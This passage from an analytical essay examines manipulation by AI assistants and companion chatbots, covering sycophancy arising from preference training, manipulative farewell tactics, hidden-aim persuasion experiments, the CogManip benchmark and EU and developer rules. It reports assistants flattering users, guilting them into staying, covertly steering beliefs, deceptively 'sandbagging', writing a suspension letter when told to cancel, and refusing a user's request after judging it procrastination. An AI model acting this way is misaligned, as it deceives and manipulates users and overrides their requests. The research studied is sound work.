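Two recent Commission proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*). The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November, would give users an off switch for addictive features and ban loot boxes for minors, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). An off switch would suit Owen, provided that he uses it in the afternoon.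 Marta could leave her feed as it is. Felix would presumably leave his on too, because he likes what it shows him, so any protection he needs would have to come from the duties to assess and reduce risk. The proposal is not yet law, and in mid-November the European Parliament and the Council had still to take positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026, *The Digital Fairness Act*).

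## Conversational assistants and companion chatbots

Ana's app could only choose her exercises. Suppose she replaces it with a conversational assistant and tells it that her brother is marrying a woman from Seville in June, and that she wants to be able to talk to the bride's grandmother. The company that runs the assistant now has her aim in her own words, with a date and a reason, which no platform could infer from twelve seconds of viewing. If the assistant suggests another half hour of practice, or a paid subscription, it can also explain how that will help her talk to the grandmother.

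This makes an assistant better than a feed at serving motives that people endorse, and also at using those motives for other ends. An assistant tuned for revenue can present almost any suggestion as a step toward what Ana said she wanted, often with partial truth, whereas a feed tuned for revenue has to find a video she will watch. She can at least question the assistant's explanation, which nobody can do with a feed. But the assistant also selects the reasons she hears, so Mitchell and Douglas's warning that a persuader can wrong someone using only good reasons applies to it directly.

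An assistant may also carry out a user's decisions. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 360 people that tested what happens when an assistant is told to cancel something but writes a letter that only suspends it. Three-quarters of the people who got this letter sent it, including 11 who reported that they still meant to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted instead, fewer people completed the task, but the letters they sent did what they had asked.

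### How approval can train a model to flatter

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can arise without anyone asking for it, because developers commonly train assistants on people's preferences between answers, and people often like being agreed with.

A simplified example shows how a mild preference can become a strong habit. Ana asks whether her essay is good, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. Of every 100 people who compare the two, 60 prefer the flattering one. A standard method gives each answer a reward, r, chosen to fit these comparisons:

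P(flattering answer preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_flattering − r_honest))

With 60 people out of 100, the difference in reward is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the model to earn as much reward as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is:

Odds of flattering after training = odds before training × e^(0.41/β)

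Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give the flattering answer or the honest one. If β is 1, it ends up flattering 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preferences. If β is 0.1, it flatters about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred honesty.

Real training involves many rewards, and some of them penalize flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chat model, because it had made the model too flattering. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which together with other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* points out that users find this kind of influence especially hard to recognize because it comes from the training process rather than from anyone's malicious instruction.

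### What flattery does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In one of two further experiments, which had 1,604 participants in total, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

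Some participants may well have been in the right, but the sycophantic chatbot would have taken their side anyway, so its agreement gave them no reason to be more confident. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. A model trained on those ratings would learn to be more sycophantic.

*Who's in Charge?*, the study that looked for users who felt "talked into" a moral position, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. It used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for those that could distort a user's picture of reality, leave her with value judgements that were not authentically hers, or lead her to act in ways that did not fit her values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. They were more common when people talked about relationships and other personal matters, and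 they became more common over time. In some of these conversations, Claude wrote entire personal messages that users then seem to have sent word for word.

Users rated these conversations higher than others. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on a distorted value judgement or in a way that did not fit their values. But users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations well, so looking for later regret would miss them.

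The study measures the potential for harm in what people typed, and a transcript rarely shows what someone did next. One in 1,000 is a small share, although at that rate a service with millions of conversations a day would have thousands of severe cases daily.

### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Most make money from advertising, subscriptions or extras, so the companies that run them have a reason to keep people talking. Users often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person, which lets the company know exactly when they mean to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found explicit goodbyes in 11% to 23% of the conversations in three collections, and much more often in long conversations.

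The researchers tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye, 200 times for each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies contained at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, used none.

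Flourish shows that a companion chatbot can let users leave without pressing them to stay. The other companies may not have deliberately designed their chatbots to do otherwise. On some of these apps, users create many of the characters, and a character in a romance may try to keep a partner from leaving because characters in romances often do. Still, a company that judges its chatbots by how long people stay has little reason to correct this.

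To measure the effects, De Freitas and his co-authors had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary farewell or one of five tactics from the apps, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table gives averages.

| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Extra time in the experiment | Extra messages |
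|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm, in a stage direction | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
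| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | | 16 seconds | 0.2 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary farewell did. The researchers' analysis linked this to curiosity and anger, and they found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept people there. They read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 43% of these, people replied politely, and in three-quarters they repeated that they were leaving, so one extra message was often just a second goodbye. Participants had said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so we can't tell from the experiment how well the tactics would work on someone who had to leave, or on someone with nobody else to talk to.

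"I want to say one more thing" is the most interesting tactic for a self-guidance account because it works through curiosity, which most people are glad to have. A friend who says it at the door isn't manipulating anyone if she has something to say. Jessie used the line with every participant in that group, whatever they had been talking about. It gave them an apparent reason to stay, but nobody had checked whether there was a real one. On Renzo's account, a company that deliberately used the line to keep people online would be manipulating them.

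De Freitas and colleagues then asked 1,137 other people to imagine that an app had sent them one of these messages. Readers of the emotional neglect or restraint messages were much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. Readers of the "one more thing" message rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to leave or complain. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulation would therefore remove the crudest tactics but keep the "one more thing" message, which works best.

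### Hidden aims, harmful and kind

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied whether a chatbot can change people's beliefs while advising them. Each of the 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain chose an everyday question about a topic such as money, health or relationships, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Before and after the conversation, they rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100.

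Two of the study's six groups talked to a neutral assistant. For the other four, the researchers gave the model a hidden aim, told it never to reveal that aim, and at each turn offered it as many as three tactics, such as guilt, flattery or an appeal to authority. The aim was harmful for two of these groups and prosocial for the other two. With a harmful aim, the model might encourage a lonely person to depend on it or steer a shopper toward sponsored products. With the matching prosocial aim, it would encourage the lonely person to seek support from other people or point the shopper to cheaper options. In each of the three pairs of groups, the model had a personal profile of each participant in only one group.

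| Type of assistant | Average shift without a profile | Average shift with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful hidden aim | 9.7 points | 10.4 points |
| Prosocial hidden aim | −2.8 points | −0.4 points |
| Neutral | 3.5 points | −0.5 points |

In the groups with hidden aims, the harmful aims moved people's beliefs about ten points toward the aim, and the prosocial aims had no detectable effect. The user profiles made no significant difference either. These profiles came from one questionnaire, so the result may not hold for assistants that have learned about their users over months of conversation.

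The prosocial groups offer a rare test of paternalistic manipulation, since the model hid its aim and used the same tactics, but for the user's benefit. The results don't show that such manipulation is ineffective and therefore harmless. Shen and colleagues suggest that many participants already agreed with the prosocial statements, which left little room for their beliefs to shift. A paternalist is most tempted to manipulate people who disagree about what is good for them, and the experiment provides little evidence about those people. One of the prosocial aims was to present several perspectives, and it is hard to see how anyone could covertly push a person toward that. Renzo's objection that the manipulator imposes an end on the other person applies regardless of how far that person's beliefs move.

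Even the ten-point shift is an average over people who varied a great deal, and it measures what they said they believed after one conversation. The researchers did not measure whether anyone later bought the sponsored product.

In the follow-up experiment, reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people talked to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. About half saw labels that named the chatbot's tactics and explained which hidden incentive each might serve. Their beliefs moved 78% less than the other participants' did. This suggests that most of the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing about it, so the influence comes close to meeting Strudler's test for manipulation.

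But no group saw such labels on an honest assistant, so the study can't show whether the labels helped people notice bad advice or made them distrust whatever the chatbot told them. The software also took the labels from the chatbot's own record of which tactic it had chosen, and a company that was manipulating its users would be unlikely to provide such a record. When the researchers tried to label replies from the text alone, two people agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all.

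### What a manipulation benchmark can detect

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for models and defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses a person's rational deliberation and steers her toward the manipulator's goal. It divides manipulation into 15 strategies, including fabrication, false urgency and emotional blackmail.

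In each of 1,000 scenarios, a model plays an assistant with a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. GPT-4o plays the user for four turns. The model writes private reasoning before each reply, and another copy of GPT-4o reads the reasoning and the reply and scores each strategy from 0 to 10. It also scores resistance from 0 to 1, based on how well the simulated user maintained independent judgement.

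Pure harnessing falls outside this definition because it does not worsen a person's deliberation, but two of the strategies come close to it. In "tactical deception", the assistant professes to share the user's goals while steering her toward a different one. In "strategic sandbagging", it pretends to be neutral while narrowing her options. Both were among the three most common strategies in the 13 models tested. The judge has a good chance of detecting them because it can read the hidden goal in the model's private reasoning.

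Higher scores for tactical deception were not significantly associated with lower resistance, and higher scores for sandbagging were associated with slightly greater resistance. These strategies could still do harm, because the resistance score measures changes in how the user thinks or what she has decided, and an assistant that works through her existing plans may not need to change either. If Ana wanted to learn Spanish at the start of a conversation and still wanted to at the end, she could get a perfect score regardless of who was profiting from her enthusiasm.

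CogManip could therefore detect some concealed harnessing but would miss harnessing that a company disclosed. It would also have trouble with flattery a model picked up in training, since its rules for recognizing flattery rely on evidence of a purpose in the model's private reasoning. It may also find manipulation where there is little or none. Yue and colleagues instruct the judge that a single unnecessary expression of sympathy can count and that it should not give zeros lightly. After they adjusted for differences in how strictly human annotators marked, the judge's scores correlated at only 0.46 with the annotators' scores.

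### Four conversations with Ana

The five questions from Ana's earlier cases can distinguish some of these influences. In the first of four conversations, Ana says goodnight and the assistant replies that it will be lonely without her. In the second, she says she wants to leave her job and open a Spanish bookshop, and the assistant calls the plan brilliant without asking about rent. In the third, it recommends a listening course whose publisher pays for recommendations, and the course is the best one for her. In the fourth, she has asked it to insist on ten minutes of speaking practice every evening, even if she complains, and it does.

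| Question | Guilt-inducing farewell | Flattery of her plan | Sponsored but good advice | Coaching she asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Her own motive? | Yes, her consideration for others | Yes, her ambition | Yes, her wish to learn | Yes, her wish to learn |
| 2. Endorses the motive, and its use? | Motive yes, use no | Motive yes, use probably not | Motive yes; use perhaps, if she knows about the payment | Both |
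| 3. Responds to reasons as well? | No | No, she overlooks the risks | Yes | Yes, perhaps better |
| 4. Whose end, and would it continue? | Company's; yes | Company's, if it trains for approval; yes | Company's and publisher's; depends on whether payment can outweigh quality | Hers; it should not |
| 5. Produced her endorsement? | No | Partly | No | No |

The farewell and the flattery both undermine Ana's self-guidance, but she is much more likely to notice the farewell, because she probably finds it odd for software to claim to be lonely. The flattery concerns something she cares about and makes her more committed to the plan, so asking whether she endorses her ambition would give a misleadingly favourable answer. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) proposes assistants that help people think by asking questions, as Socrates did, instead of guiding them toward choices someone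 else thinks are good for them. Asking Ana what rent she could afford would have helped her more than praise. But questions can steer people too, and an assistant that asked only about rent, and never about why she wanted the shop, might talk her out of a good idea.

The sponsored course is case (d) again, except that the assistant now gives Ana reasons. They may all be true, and she may learn a lot from them. As with the two versions of (d), it matters whether the publisher's payment only breaks ties between equally good courses or could put a worse course first. Ana can't tell from one good recommendation which policy the assistant follows, and an assistant that can explain the merits of any course will make both policies look the same. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, it promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers, and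 not let them influence what the answers said.

Coaching looks like the simplest case, but it can go wrong later. Yang describes assistants that let the picture they have built up of a user override her current request without her permission, and calls this "relational schema lock-in". One user reported that an assistant refused to write another image prompt because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day, which the assistant took as procrastination. Yang contrasts this with sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user says now.

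Ana has given permission, so the assistant isn't locking her in when it insists on Monday. But suppose on Thursday she says she is done with Spanish. She may be tired or may have changed her mind, and the assistant has the same problem Irving had with Tonya. Ana could settle this in advance by asking the assistant to object once and then give way, or to accept a cancellation only if she makes it in the morning, much as people in the screen-time experiment set their limits a day ahead.

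### Rules on impaired decisions and harm

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Its main ban on manipulation covers a system only if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone.

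A guilt-inducing farewell probably meets the first condition, but two extra minutes of chatting are not a significant harm. The flattery might cost Ana her savings, which could be a significant harm, but a regulator would have to show that the flattery was a "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique and not a side effect of training. Good sponsored advice meets neither the impairment condition nor the harm condition. The main ban therefore does not cover pure harnessing.

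Article 5 also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or their social or economic situation. Because this ban does not mention impaired decisions, it could in principle apply to a chatbot that used a poor man's sensible wish to get out of debt to sell him something ruinous, even if he reasoned as well as ever. But it also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, so it would not help Ana in the case of the listening course.

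*Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that the Act is badly suited to therapeutic chatbots in particular. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but a chatbot may reinforce someone's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Telling users that they are talking to a machine doesn't solve this, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is one. The paper cites evidence that such labels can even increase users' trust.

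EU consumer law comes closer to covering the sponsored course. It treats hiding a commercial purpose as misleading if this is likely to make the average consumer make a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have made, so Ana doesn't have to show that the course was bad. But once the company discloses the payment, the arrangement is no more objectionable under consumer law than an ordinary advertisement.

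### Rules that developers write for their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, has a wider scope. Under it, Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution also treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude would not be comfortable telling the person about the influence, or would expect her to be upset if she found out. This test resembles the second half of question 2, and it can apply to influence that leaves her judgement intact.

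The constitution applies something close to Frankfurt's test to reliance, accepting the forms that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude need not teach her. But if she has said that she wants to improve, doing everything for her would be a disservice. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend who cares about them, because they gain something from it and not out of compulsion.

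Suppose the assistant ends each of Ana's lessons with a charming story about Seville, because people who hear the stories stay 20 minutes longer. She enjoys them, her Spanish doesn't suffer, and she goes to bed on time. Article 5 doesn't apply here. The constitution might, since it instructs Claude not to foster engagement that isn't in the person's genuine interest. But its test is whether Ana benefits, so if the stories are worth 20 minutes of her evening, it allows them even if the company chose them to keep her longer. It therefore allows the kind of harnessing in case (d).

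The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether through psychological manipulation or through selective emphasis or omission. It also rules out pursuing revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself. An assistant that follows this rule may recommend a subscription because it suits a user, but not because OpenAI would earn money from it, even if the subscription suits the user perfectly. The rule concerns whose goal determines the influence, so it covers harnessing a person's motivations even when this causes no impairment or loss. The Model Spec also tells the assistant not to flatter people or encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

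Neither document bars other businesses from pursuing commercial aims in products they build on these models. A language school could use either model as a tutor and have it recommend the school's own courses, as long as this didn't involve deceiving or manipulating the pupils. Both companies can also rewrite their rules, and Ana can't enforce them.

Another difficulty is that these rules mostly cover a model's aims, while training determines which habits it keeps. A model that isn't trying to earn money might still flatter Ana, because people gave flattering answers a thumbs-up and the company kept the version they liked. To address that kind of influence, a rule would have to cover how the company chooses between versions of its model. For example, it could require the company to ask a sample of users a month later whether the advice had been good, and to give those answers more weight than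 the original thumbs-up.
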